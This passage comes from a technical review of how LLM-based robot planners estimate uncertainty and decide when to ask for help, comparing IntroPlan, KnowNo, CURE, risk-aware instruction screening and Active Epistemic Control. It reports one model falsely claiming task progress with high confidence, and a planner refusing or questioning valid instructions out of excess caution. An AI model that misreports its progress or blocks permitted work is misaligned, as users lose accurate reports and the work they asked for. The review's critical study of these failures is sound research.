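The gap between IntroPlan and Retrieval-Q-CoT with GPT-4 was 36 points on these tasks, about three times as large as on the mixed set. Some of this gap probably comes from knowledge about plastic, metal and heat. But a planner can also learn from the labelled examples that the correct response to a dangerous instruction is "an option not listed here". Without learning this convention, a planner that knows metal doesn't belong in a microwave can still be marked wrong for choosing something else. The results don't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes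 to the gap.

### Unfamiliar objects

On the 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, the advantage was smaller:

| Model | Method | Success | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Retrieval-Q-CoT | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | IntroPlan, direct | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | Retrieval-Q-CoT | 91.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | IntroPlan, direct | 92.0% | 84.0% |

In one of these tasks, the user wants "a drink with a kick of caffeine and citrus flavor", and the counter holds a sparkling water, a grape soda and a Mountain Dew. The retrieved entries are about drinks that are caffeinated, not too carbonated or not too sweet. None mentions Mountain Dew, so the model has to use its own knowledge to recognise it. The entries mainly show how to compare each option with the request.

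With GPT-3.5, this demonstration still raised the exact set rate by 29 points. With GPT-4, success differed by only one task, and the 8-point difference in exact set rate is suggestive at best because there were only 100 tasks. IntroPlan's exact set rate with GPT-4 fell from 94.5% on familiar scenes to 84.0% on new ones, so some of its strength on the main test came from having very similar examples available.

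A model from 2026 would have more knowledge about kitchens than GPT-4 Turbo did, and it might improve even less with general examples of this kind. Labels that encode a convention or a household's rules could remain useful because a model can't infer these from general knowledge.

### How many examples, and at what cost

The knowledge base can be fairly small. Liang and colleagues tried 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 entries with GPT-3.5. On Mobile Manipulation, 100 entries were enough for good results. The safety tasks benefited from more entries, but the gains were small beyond 200.

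Building the knowledge base takes two language model calls per task, one to list the options and one to write the rationale, so 200 entries need about 400 calls. This happens only once. People also have to mark the valid actions, which probably takes more effort than running the model, and conformal prediction needs additional labelled tasks for calibration.

Unlike KnowNo, the planner has to read three extra examples and write a rationale for each new task. This makes every decision slower and more expensive, though it needs far fewer model runs than sampling 20 answers.

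### Did calibration tasks retrieve themselves?

The paper doesn't state whether the knowledge base and the calibration set share tasks. If they do, a calibration task could retrieve its own answer and make the threshold too high.

The damage would be a success rate below the target. Suppose the copied answers made the model so confident during calibration that the threshold rose to 0.90. If the intended action scored at least 0.90 on only 70% of new tasks, the success rate would be 70% instead of the target of 85%.

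Nothing similar happened on Safe Mobile Manipulation, where conformal IntroPlan reached 87.5%. With 200 test tasks, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a small leak could have gone unnoticed, but a serious one is unlikely.

Developers can avoid the problem by splitting 400 labelled tasks evenly between the knowledge base and calibration, since 200 knowledge-base entries work almost as well as 400. With the smaller calibration set, they would need a slightly stricter setting, calibrating for about 90.5% instead of 89%, to have 99 in 100 calibration sets meet an 85% target.

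### Repeated rows and a missed target

All nine Prompt Set results on clear, ambiguous and novel tasks are identical for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, including the exact set rates of 51.0%, 52.5% and 46.0%. On the original test tasks, the two models were far apart, with GPT-3.5 at 44.5% and GPT-4 Turbo at 76.0%. Nine matches can't be a coincidence, and the most likely explanation is that someone copied the GPT-3.5 results into the GPT-4 table.

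As printed, the exact-set score for GPT-4 with Prompt Set drops 25 points when all the instructions are clear, compared with only 6.5 points when reasoning is added. The Prompt Set results for GPT-4 on these three sets seem too unreliable to use. The same table gives Auto-CoT 91.5% success on the 100 novel tasks, which no whole number of successes can produce. Neither problem affects the comparison between IntroPlan and Retrieval-Q-CoT, but both suggest that the tables needed another check.

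KnowNo's success rate on Mobile Manipulation was 83.0% with both models, against a target of 85%. This shortfall alone is not evidence that the guarantee failed, because a test on 200 tasks would give 83.0% or less about one time in four even if the true success rate were exactly 85%.

However, Liang and colleagues say that they used the stricter calibration from the original KnowNo work. With 400 calibration tasks, it should produce about 89% success on average, and a result of 83.0% or lower would occur only about 2% of the time, even allowing for variation between calibration sets. With GPT-4, KnowNo also did better on the separate clear and ambiguous sets, at 95.0% and 93.5%, than on the original tasks, while every other method did best on the original tasks. Perhaps the researchers applied the stricter calibration differently from how they describe it, or the calibration and test tasks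 differed. At its intended level, KnowNo would have had a higher success rate but also a higher help rate, so the shortfall probably didn't create IntroPlan's advantage.

### Guessing what the user prefers

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested planners on requests such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", where several drinks would do but the user prefers one. The planner had to choose an action and got a point only if it chose the preferred one. Knowing that several drinks are valid doesn't help it choose among them.

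One baseline, called IP, appears to be introspective planning. On kitchen tasks from AmbiK, it chose the preferred action 51.1% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a language model with no information about the user. On Mobile Manipulation, IP scored 30.2% and the language model 30.8%. A system that first asked the user a few questions and turned the answers into written rules reached 83.3% on the kitchen tasks and 67.1% on Mobile Manipulation.

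This is roughly what one would expect if only the user has the missing information. The planner couldn't ask for clarification, so the test isn't evidence against IntroPlan's ability to recognise ambiguity. But the result limits what developers can expect from a general knowledge base, and IntroPlan's high exact set rates don't show that its confidence predicts success on other kinds of task.

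## CURE: an outside test of IntroPlan and a learned measure of familiarity

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Yin and colleagues tested IntroPlan on kitchen tasks and found that its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which plans would fail. Their own system, CURE, did much better on the same tasks.

CURE scores a plan after the planner has written it, so it works with any planner. It uses small neural networks that developers train in advance on known tasks, instead of retrieving knowledge as IntroPlan does. For a new task, these networks estimate how familiar the task is, how ambiguous the instruction is and how likely the plan is to succeed.

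The small networks need numbers rather than text as input, so the program feeds the instruction, the scene and the plan to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and takes the model's internal activations at the last token. These activations form the task vector, which is the only input to the small networks. The Llama model needs no further training.

### Familiarity as a prediction error

CURE measures familiarity with random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, developed to make game-playing programs explore. The method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into arbitrary but fixed numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the known tasks. It does this well for tasks like the ones it trained on and badly for others, so its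 error on a new task $T$ indicates how unfamiliar the task is:

$$A_{\text{sim}} = \lVert f_{\text{target}}(T) - f_{\text{pred}}(T) \rVert$$

Despite the subscript, a larger value means that the task is *less* similar to the known ones.

Suppose the target network's output for "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" is (0.3000, −0.2000). A predictor that trained on many such requests might output (0.3012, −0.1984), an error of 0.002. For "hang the wet coat by the door", which resembles nothing in the training data, the target output is (0.100, 0.400) and the predictor's is (0.120, 0.415), an error of 0.025. (These numbers are invented, and real outputs are much longer.)

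Learning to copy random numbers has an advantage over predicting something useful, such as the next camera image, because fewer things besides unfamiliarity can cause errors. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in whatever the network has to predict, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates unfamiliarity. Randomness can mislead a program that seeks out images it can't predict. It may get stuck in front of a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the program watches. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, and developers can choose a predictor with enough capacity to copy it, so poor training is the only cause of error left besides unfamiliarity.

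If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible input, all tasks would look familiar. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so it had not learned to copy the target everywhere. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method, the gradual fading of the signal and sensitivity to how developers initialise the random network. In CURE, fading could become a problem if developers kept training the predictor on every new task.

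Familiarity also doesn't measure whether a plan is right. If the planner put metal bowls in the microwave throughout the training tasks, doing so again would look familiar. A high error indicates only that the task is unusual, whereas a retrieved note can supply the missing fact that metal is unsafe in a microwave.

### Ambiguity, expected success and the combined score

A separate network estimates how ambiguous the instruction is and how likely the plan is to succeed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers use a program or a language model to generate its training examples, each labeled for whether the instruction was ambiguous and whether the plan succeeded. The network learns to predict success only from the clear tasks, so failures caused by guessing the wrong soda don't lower its estimates of success.

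Yin and colleagues also tried a slower way to detect ambiguity. They give a language model the instruction and ask it to name every object and every destination that fits. The ambiguity score is 1 if the model names more than one object or more than one destination, and 0 otherwise.

The formula for the total uncertainty is:

$$U = 1 - \alpha_1(1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

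Here $A_{\text{amb}}$ is the ambiguity, $p$ is the expected success rate, and the weights are $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 0.6$ and $\alpha_3 = 30$. The table applies the formula to three tasks with invented inputs.

| Task | Ambiguity | Expected success | Familiarity error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Bring me a soda (Coke or Pepsi) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.68 |
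| Hang the wet coat by the door | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.90 |

For the soda, the calculation is 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.68. Full ambiguity multiplies the expected success by 0.4, which is reasonable for a planner that has to guess between two cans. The familiarity term has no upper limit, so the total can exceed 1 for a very unfamiliar task and therefore isn't a probability of failure.

The soda and the coat both get high scores, but asking the user would help only with the soda. CURE calculates the three inputs separately, so a developer could have the robot ask when ambiguity is high and hand over the task when familiarity is low.

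### Asking the model how sure it is

Yin and colleagues compared CURE with IntroPlan, KnowNo and several ways of having the model state its confidence. They took the stated-confidence prompts from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, and adapted them to a robot at an office kitchen counter with two drawers and three bins:

| Method | What the prompt asks for |
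|---|---|
| Plain | An action and a confidence from 0 to 100%, with no explanation |
| Step by step | A written analysis, then an action and a confidence |
| Top-k | The *k* best actions, each with a probability of being correct |
| Multi-step | A breakdown into steps with a confidence for each, then an overall confidence |
| Self-probing | An action first, then, in a separate session, a confidence in that action |

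The more elaborate prompts are meant to reduce overconfidence. Top-k is meant to make the model account for other possible answers. The original multi-step method multiplies the confidences of the steps, so five steps at 90% each give an overall confidence of 59%. Self-probing is based on the observation that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The robot version partly defeats this purpose because its prompt presents the action as the model's own response.

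Xiong and colleagues tested these prompts on question-answering tasks with models that are now old. With the plain prompt, most confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 had an average calibration error of 18% and a ROC-AUC of 0.63. Better prompts reduced the calibration error more than they improved the ROC-AUC. In an extreme case, GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt stated 100% confidence in every answer to school maths problems, yet its calibration error was only 6.4%.

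### Two ways to score a ranking

Yin and colleagues report two measures of how well confidence ranks tasks. Spearman correlation ranks the tasks once by confidence and once by outcome, then compares the two rankings. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of task $i$, and $n$ tasks without ties, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other.

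The other measure assumes that a person takes over the tasks with the lowest confidence and always succeeds. The success rate rises as the help rate goes from 0 to 100%, and good confidence estimates make it rise quickly. For example, suppose a planner alone would succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and a person takes over 20. With ideal estimates, the planner would have failed all 20 of those tasks, so the person's help raises the success rate to 80%. With random estimates, it would have failed about 8 of them, and the success rate is about 68%. If it would have failed 14, the success rate is 74%, halfway between the two.

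The normalised area makes this comparison across all help rates:

$$A = \frac{\text{actual area} - \text{random area}}{\text{ideal area} - \text{random area}}$$

$A$ is 0 for random estimates and 1 for ideal ones, regardless of how often the planner succeeds without help. If every task either succeeds or fails, $A$ equals twice the ROC-AUC minus 1, so the results are easy to compare with those of other studies.

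Spearman correlation, in contrast, depends heavily on how many plans fail. With many tasks, no tied confidences and a share $f$ of failures, the two measures are related by:

$$\rho = A\sqrt{3f(1-f)}$$

If 40% of plans fail, a perfect ranking has a correlation of 0.85. If only 5% fail, an equally perfect ranking gets just 0.38.

### Results in the kitchen and on the tabletop

The kitchen tasks follow those in KnowNo, and the planner is Llama 3.3 70B. The published p-values imply about 300 tasks. The ROC-AUC values in the table come from converting the area.

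| Method | Correlation | Area | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntroPlan | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Self-probing, from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.181 | 0.094 | 0.55 |
| Self-probing | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| Plain stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.62 |
| Step by step | 0.247 | 0.273 | 0.64 |
| Top-k | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.64 |
| Multi-step | 0.247 | 0.297 | 0.65 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.70 |
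| Ambiguity question | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.69 |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.74 |
| KnowNo with the ambiguity question | 0.426 | 0.501 | 0.75 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.77 |
| CURE with the ambiguity question | 0.466 | 0.547 | 0.77 |

IntroPlan's correlation has a p-value of 0.60, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Every elaborate prompt except self-probing did slightly better than the plain one. KnowNo's letter probabilities did better than any stated confidence.

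The ambiguity question did surprisingly well for a single yes-or-no signal. Yin and colleagues define this method in two ways. The main text uses only the answer to the question, while a formula in the appendix adds the success and familiarity estimates. The results fit the main text's definition. Without ties, the correlation could be at most 0.87 times the area, but here it is larger than the area itself, as expected from a score with only two values. The formula for KnowNo with the ambiguity question also includes the trained success estimate, so that combination requires training.

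Familiarity, the most unusual part of CURE, raised the ROC-AUC only modestly, from 0.74 to 0.77. Most of CURE's advantage therefore comes from the network trained on labelled successes and failures.

In the tabletop task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model planned how to move coloured blocks and bowls in a simulator. Yin and colleagues did not test IntroPlan or the ambiguity question on this task.

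| Method | Correlation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| Multi-step | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Plain stated confidence | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| Self-probing | 0.282 | 0.301 |
| Step by step | 0.312 | 0.320 |
| KnowNo | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.635 | 0.732 |

CURE's lead is much larger here, again mostly because of the trained network. Top-k and multi-step were the best stated-confidence prompts in the kitchen but the worst on the tabletop. Either the task or the smaller model could explain the change, but a developer can't choose a prompt based on one test.

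### Why did IntroPlan score so low?

In the original IntroPlan experiments, IntroPlan found the exact set of valid actions far more often than KnowNo did. In the CURE test, KnowNo's confidence had some predictive value and IntroPlan's had none. These results can both be right, because the first measures how often a planner identifies exactly the valid actions and the second measures whether its confidence is predictive.

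Yin and colleagues suggest that IntroPlan's "high initial success rate" may explain its low score. A high success rate could explain the low correlation, since a planner that fails on 5% of tasks can't have a correlation above 0.38. But it doesn't explain why IntroPlan's area was also close to zero, because the area measure removes this effect.

A high success rate could still matter because it leaves few failures to rank. If 15 of 300 tasks failed, an uncertainty score unrelated to failure would have a 95% chance of getting an area between −0.30 and 0.30. IntroPlan's true area could then be as good as that of plain stated confidence (0.236), though probably not as good as KnowNo's or CURE's. If 120 tasks failed, the range would shrink to about ±0.13, and IntroPlan's low area would be hard to attribute to chance.

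The results table doesn't include success rates, but the ratio of correlation to area for KnowNo and CURE implies that about 40% of their plans failed. A rate of 60% would fit the formula equally well, but 40% is closer to the 38% of tasks that KnowNo's original kitchen planner failed without help. It would be odd if IntroPlan failed much less often, unless a set containing both sodas counted as a success, as it did for Liang and colleagues.

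The more convincing explanation is that the test discarded IntroPlan's main output. IntroPlan produces a set of actions, while both measures need a single number. For KnowNo, Yin and colleagues used the probability of the most likely letter. They describe their version of IntroPlan in one sentence and don't explain where its number came from, but it was most likely the letter probability too. Suppose the model has just written that A (the Coke) and B (the Pepsi) are both valid, and is then prompted for one letter. It may give A a probability near 1, so the number would not reflect the ambiguity that the model correctly identified in its rationale.

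The published figures give some support to this. IntroPlan's correlation is six times its area, which can't happen without ties, so many tasks probably had the same confidence. That would make sense if nearly all the letter probabilities were close to 1. With values this small, however, the way the code handled ties could also be the cause.

Direct prediction, IntroPlan's more accurate version, offers a natural measure of uncertainty in whether the model names one action or several. The ambiguity question works in almost the same way and reached a correlation of 0.433 without a knowledge base. IntroPlan might well have matched that if Yin and colleagues had scored it by the number of actions it named, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

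The change of language model is a less likely explanation. A weaker model could hurt a method that relies on written reasoning, but Llama 3.3 70B is fairly capable and newer than the GPT models in the original experiments.

The test is therefore reasonable evidence against using a letter probability as confidence after the model has read retrieved examples and written a rationale. It is weak evidence against IntroPlan's ability to decide when to ask. It also can't show whether retrieval or the rationale made the results worse, because no tested version of IntroPlan had only one of them.

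### Stated confidence in other tests

Stated confidence has done better elsewhere. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, tested similar prompts on agents in the video game Minecraft, with 30 tasks that ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. The agents stated their confidence in what they perceived as well as in what they planned to do. These are the results for GPT-4V:

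| Prompt | Calibration error | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Separate session | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Top-k | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Step by step | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Plan first, then solve | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped far more here than in the CURE kitchen. Having the agent sample other actions, reinterpret the scene and consider hypothetical situations raised GPT-4V's ROC-AUC with the plain prompt from 0.69 to 0.83, but required extra model calls. With 30 tasks, the small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.69 and 0.83 is more substantial. Two models trained specifically for Minecraft did worse with every prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that this training damaged the models' general language ability, including their ability to express uncertainty.

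Newer models also seem to rank their own chances better than Llama 3.3 did. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Xiaomi on 100 tasks in simulated homes. Before acting, each model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated its confidence that the forecast was exactly right. The ROC-AUC of this confidence ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.62 for plain stated confidence in the CURE kitchen. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the question differ, but CURE's lead over stated confidence would probably be smaller with a current model.

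All eight models were still overconfident. The simulator sometimes interfered with the robot, in one case by making it drop bread it was supposed to eat. The bread was in view on the floor, but one model took the robot's empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence. Confidence was generally less reliable for single steps like this than for the overall state of the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash did little better than chance on single steps, with a ROC-AUC of 0.53.

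Overconfidence is easier to correct than a poor ranking of answers by confidence. Yang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve that converts each model's stated confidence to a more realistic one, and the calibration error fell for every model and type of judgment. The curve never reverses the order of two confidence values, so it can't help a model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

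### What CURE needs from the developer

CURE's advantage comes partly from training its network on labelled outcomes from the kind of task it will later score. Prompting a model to state its confidence doesn't use these outcomes. IntroPlan also uses labels, but they mark which actions are valid, not which of the planner's own plans failed.

Yin and colleagues also tuned CURE's weights in the same kitchen setting where they compared it with the other methods. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the ambiguity weight and from 0 to 3,000 for the familiarity weight, and kept the ones with the best results. If they tuned on the test tasks themselves, CURE's kitchen scores are somewhat too high. The tabletop results ease this concern, because CURE did even better there with the same weights.

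The familiarity weight of 30 is unlikely to suit other systems. The size of the error depends on the random network and on the scale of the task vectors, so a developer who switches to another language model would have to retune the weight. A random network can't adjust to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues rescale them. Without rescaling, the network's outputs may vary so little that they carry almost no information.

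Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE needs new training for each set of tasks. In an unfamiliar environment its uncertainty stays high, so the robot acts safely but keeps stopping or asking for help. If a household buys a deep fryer, a developer using IntroPlan can add a few labelled entries about hot oil to the knowledge base, whereas a developer using CURE has to collect new examples, label their outcomes and retrain the networks.

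## Checking instructions and actions against a record of the environment

IntroPlan and CURE both take the description of the current scene as given. A robot that works in one home for months can also keep a record of that home, such as a map of its rooms and objects, and compare each request or plan with it. For example, if the only bowl in sight is metal, the record can show whether the kitchen also has a plastic one.

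### Scoring an instruction before planning starts

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, check each instruction against a map before the robot plans anything. The map lists the rooms of a home and the objects in each room, with every object's type, position and properties. A language model reads the instruction and a short text summary of the map, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

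- **Ambiguity** ($s_a$) is high if the instruction fits several objects, as "Go to the chair" does in a home with several chairs.
- **Missing object** ($s_h$) is high if the instruction names something that is not on the map, such as a piano. The paper's term is "hallucination", although here it is the user who names the object.
- **Contradiction** ($s_c$) is high if the map contains the things named but not in that combination, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom.

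The program combines them into a total:

$$R = 0.3\,s_a + 0.4\,s_h + 0.3\,s_c$$

Fixed rules then settle what happens, in this order:

1. Reject the instruction if the missing-object score is above 0.80 or the contradiction score is above 0.85.
2. Ask the user for clarification if the ambiguity score is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, use the total: execute the instruction at 0.30 or below, ask at up to 0.70, and reject above that.

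The first two rules need separate ceilings because a weighted total can hide a serious problem. Sobczak and colleagues give the example of an instruction with a missing-object score of 0.9 and zeros for the other two scores. Its total is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so under the third rule the robot would ask for clarification about an object that doesn't exist. The ceiling makes the robot reject the instruction instead. The table adds three instructions with invented scores.

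| Instruction | Ambiguity | Missing object | Contradiction | Total | Using the total alone | With the ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sofa in the living room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | execute | execute |
| Go to the chair | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | execute | ask |
| Go to the piano | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | ask | reject |
| Go to the refrigerator in the bedroom | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | execute | reject |

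The ceilings do nearly all the screening. An instruction that passes the first two rules can total at most 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, so the rule that rejects totals above 0.70 never applies. The total is also quite permissive. An instruction with a missing-object score of 0.75 or a contradiction score of 0.85 still counts as safe to execute if its other two scores are zero. The planner partly makes up for this later by looking up each object on the map before it writes the plan, when it can still ask or refuse.

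The three scores are a kind of stated confidence, since the model writes them down. Unlike in the CURE test's prompts, the model has a map to compare the instruction with, and it reports each problem separately. If the user asks for "a soda" and the map shows a Coke and a Pepsi, a high ambiguity score leads the planner to ask which one the user wants. If the missing-object score is high, the planner refuses and can name the missing object.

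### More faults caught, fewer plans completed

Sobczak and colleagues tested the risk-aware system on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 navigation instructions for a single apartment. They compared it with two other planners that also used GPT-5.4-mini. The plain planner's prompt lists the objects but not their positions. The tool-using planner can search the full map and measure distances. The risk-aware system plans with the same tools, so comparing it with the tool-using planner isolates the effect of the risk scores. The table shows the number of instructions for which each planner made the right decision (execute, ask or reject). The last row gives the number of plans that visited exactly the right objects in the right order.

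| Instructions | Number | Plain planner | Tool-using planner | Risk-aware planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 34 | 33 (97.06%) | 34 (100%) | 31 (91.18%) |
| Several targets | 61 | 57 (93.44%) | 48 (78.69%) | 44 (72.13%) |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 32 (78.05%) | 24 (58.54%) | 36 (87.80%) |
| Missing object | 40 | 27 (67.50%) | 37 (92.50%) | 33 (82.50%) |
| Contradictory | 30 | 26 (86.67%) | 26 (86.67%) | 29 (96.67%) |
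| All | 206 | 175 (84.95%) | 169 (82.04%) | 173 (83.98%) |
| Correct plans, several targets | 61 | 49 (80.33%) | 40 (65.57%) | 26 (42.62%) |

Some of these percentage gaps amount to only a few instructions. The risk-aware planner handled four more ambiguous instructions and three more contradictory ones than the plain planner, but two fewer instructions overall. Even if those four were the only ambiguous instructions on which the two planners differed, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The risk-aware planner also handled 12 more ambiguous instructions than the tool-using planner, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. Risk scores therefore do seem to help a planner with map tools notice ambiguous instructions.

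They helped less with missing objects. Searching the map shows whether it contains a piano, and the tool-using planner got 37 of these 40 instructions right. The risk-aware planner got 33 right, as did the crudest planner in the comparison, which matches words in the instruction to object types and goes to the nearest match.

The largest gap in the table is in the last row, where the risk-aware planner produced 23 fewer correct plans than the plain one for instructions with several targets. Sobczak and colleagues attribute this to caution, but caution explains only about half of its failures. The risk-aware planner refused or questioned 17 of the 61 instructions, all of them valid, and got 18 of the remaining 44 plans wrong. The tool-using planner got 8 of 48 wrong with the same tools. It is unclear why adding a check beforehand should make the plans worse.

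More than half of the instructions in TRUST-NAV are faulty, which is probably far more than in an ordinary home. The risk-aware planner made the right decision on 98 of the 111 faulty instructions and 75 of the 95 valid ones. The plain planner got 85 and 90 right. If only one instruction in 20 were faulty and these rates stayed the same, the plain planner would be right 94% of the time and the risk-aware one 79%. The extra caution would then make sense only if mistakes on faulty instructions were very serious. TRUST-NAV doesn't test this, because its faults concern which object the user means and whether it exists, not physical danger.

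### Keeping observed facts apart from predictions

A plan can fail even when the instruction is clear and consistent with the map, because the plan may depend on something the robot hasn't seen yet. For example, to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, a robot needs to know where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. The facts that must hold for a plan to work are called its *preconditions*. The robot can check them by looking, which is reliable but slow, or a model can predict them, which is quick but sometimes wrong.

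Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, combines the two and keeps their results in separate stores. The grounded store contains only facts that the robot has observed. The belief store contains predictions, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The program treats a fact that is in neither store as unknown, not as false. Active Epistemic Control (AEC) works as follows:

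1. A language model writes several candidate plans. For each plan it lists the preconditions and whether each one has to be true or false.
2. The program picks a precondition that is in neither store. A predictive model estimates the probability that it is true, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. If the probability is close to 0.5 or the uncertainty is above a threshold, the robot checks the fact in the environment. The program adds the result to the grounded store and discards every plan that needed the opposite.
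4. Otherwise, the program adds the prediction to the belief store and discards every plan that conflicts with it.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no precondition is unresolved, no plan is left or the robot has used up its allowance of checks.
6. The program takes the best remaining plan and tests it using only the grounded store. The robot carries out the plan if it passes.

Suppose there are two plans for heating soup in the plastic bowl, one that takes the bowl from the counter and one that takes it from the cupboard. The model predicts with 97% probability and low uncertainty that the bowl is in the cupboard, so the program discards the counter plan without checking. If the bowl is actually on the counter, the program has discarded the correct plan. But the robot can't commit to the cupboard plan based on the prediction alone, because nobody has observed the bowl there. The error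 delays the robot, which has to plan again.

The predictive model uses only the grounded store, not earlier predictions. Otherwise, a wrong guess that the bowl is in the cupboard could lead to a second guess that the household keeps its clean dishes there, and the two guesses would seem to confirm each other.

The final test has two parts. First, every precondition must be in the grounded store or follow from it by fixed logical rules. Second, the program applies the plan's effects and tests whether the resulting state is compatible with the goal. The second part comes from *Teaching LLMs to Ask* (Qu, 2026), which calls it a "pullback", a term from category theory. It uses exact tests to check whether the final state has the required resources, meets the goal's conditions and stays within the time limit. The system in that paper marked each precondition as satisfied, violated or unknown,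 and resolved the unknown ones by adding a step to the plan or asking a question. On how-to tasks with some requirements withheld, 14.9% of its plans violated a resource limit, compared with 26.0% for the best alternative.

AEC's published algorithm has a gap between steps 4 and 6. Once the program has predicted a precondition, it no longer counts that precondition as unresolved, so the robot never checks it. If the best remaining plan depends on the prediction, the plan fails the final test even when the prediction is right, unless another check happens to reveal the fact. Predictions therefore save checks mainly on plans that the program discards. A simple fix would be to check the best plan's predicted preconditions before testing the plan.

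### What the guarantee covers

The separation leads to a simple guarantee. If $Q$ is the set of facts that the robot checked after the start, and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the largest probability that the stored value of fact $p$ is wrong, then the chance that an accepted plan can be carried out is:

$$P(\text{feasible}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p)$$

This formula leaves out wrong predictions because the final test never uses them. With five checked facts and an error rate of at most 1% for each, an accepted plan is feasible at least 95% of the time. With 20 facts and an error rate of 5%, the lower bound is zero.

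The formula also assumes that everything in the robot's first observation was correct and that the final test is sound. It covers only the plans that the robot accepts, so a system that rejected every plan would satisfy it. It doesn't cover task ambiguity either. If the user asks for a soda, a plan to fetch the Coke could pass every test even if the user wanted the Pepsi.

### Tests in simulated homes and laboratories

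Qu tested AEC on the 134 test tasks of ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent might have to find an apple, cool it and put it somewhere. AEC's average success rate was 98.7%. The next best system, from *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), averaged 98.3%. Both averages weight six kinds of task equally, and each system scored a few points below 100% on two of them. These figures are consistent with about two failed tasks per system, so there is no real difference between them.

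AEC's predictive model is a version of WALL-E, which learns rules from its own wrong predictions. AEC succeeded on 88% of tasks at first and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from failures, so separating facts from predictions does not account for the gain of about ten points.

ALFWorld is a fairly easy test of a system that relies on observed facts. As Zhou and colleagues explain in the WALL-E 2.0 paper, the text version gives the agent correct information directly, without the agent having to interpret images. A robot with a camera could mistake the metal bowl for the plastic one, and AEC would store the mistake as a grounded fact.

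The second test used ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where agents carry out long tasks such as experiments. These are the scores with Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge model | 60.12 | 54.75 |
| AEC | 61.36 | 58.62 |

The world knowledge model predicts missing facts without checking them. Its scores come from *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (2024) and are average rewards that include partial credit, so a score of 58.62 doesn't mean that the agent completed 58.62% of tasks. The gain is larger on new tasks, as one would expect if checking matters more when predictions are less reliable. But Qu gives few details of this experiment and, in one part of the paper, still describes it as planned. In *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, an ordinary GPT-4 agent without any such components scored 65.09 on the new tasks, so a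 stronger language model could make up for the missing checks.

The most informative results come from removing parts of AEC on ALFWorld:

| Version | Failure rate | Rounds of replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Full AEC | 2% | 3 |
| Without the uncertainty rule for when to check | 4% | 5 |
| Without the final test | 9% | 6 |

Without the final test, the robot can act on a plan that only predictions support, and failures rise by 7 percentage points, or about nine tasks out of 134. This is good evidence for the central idea that the robot can use predictions to narrow the choice of plans but shouldn't choose one on predictions alone. The uncertainty rule matters less, since the difference it makes is two points, which could easily be chance. AEC's results also depend on which language model writes the plans. It succeeds on 98% of tasks with GPT-4 and 91% with Llama 3 8B.

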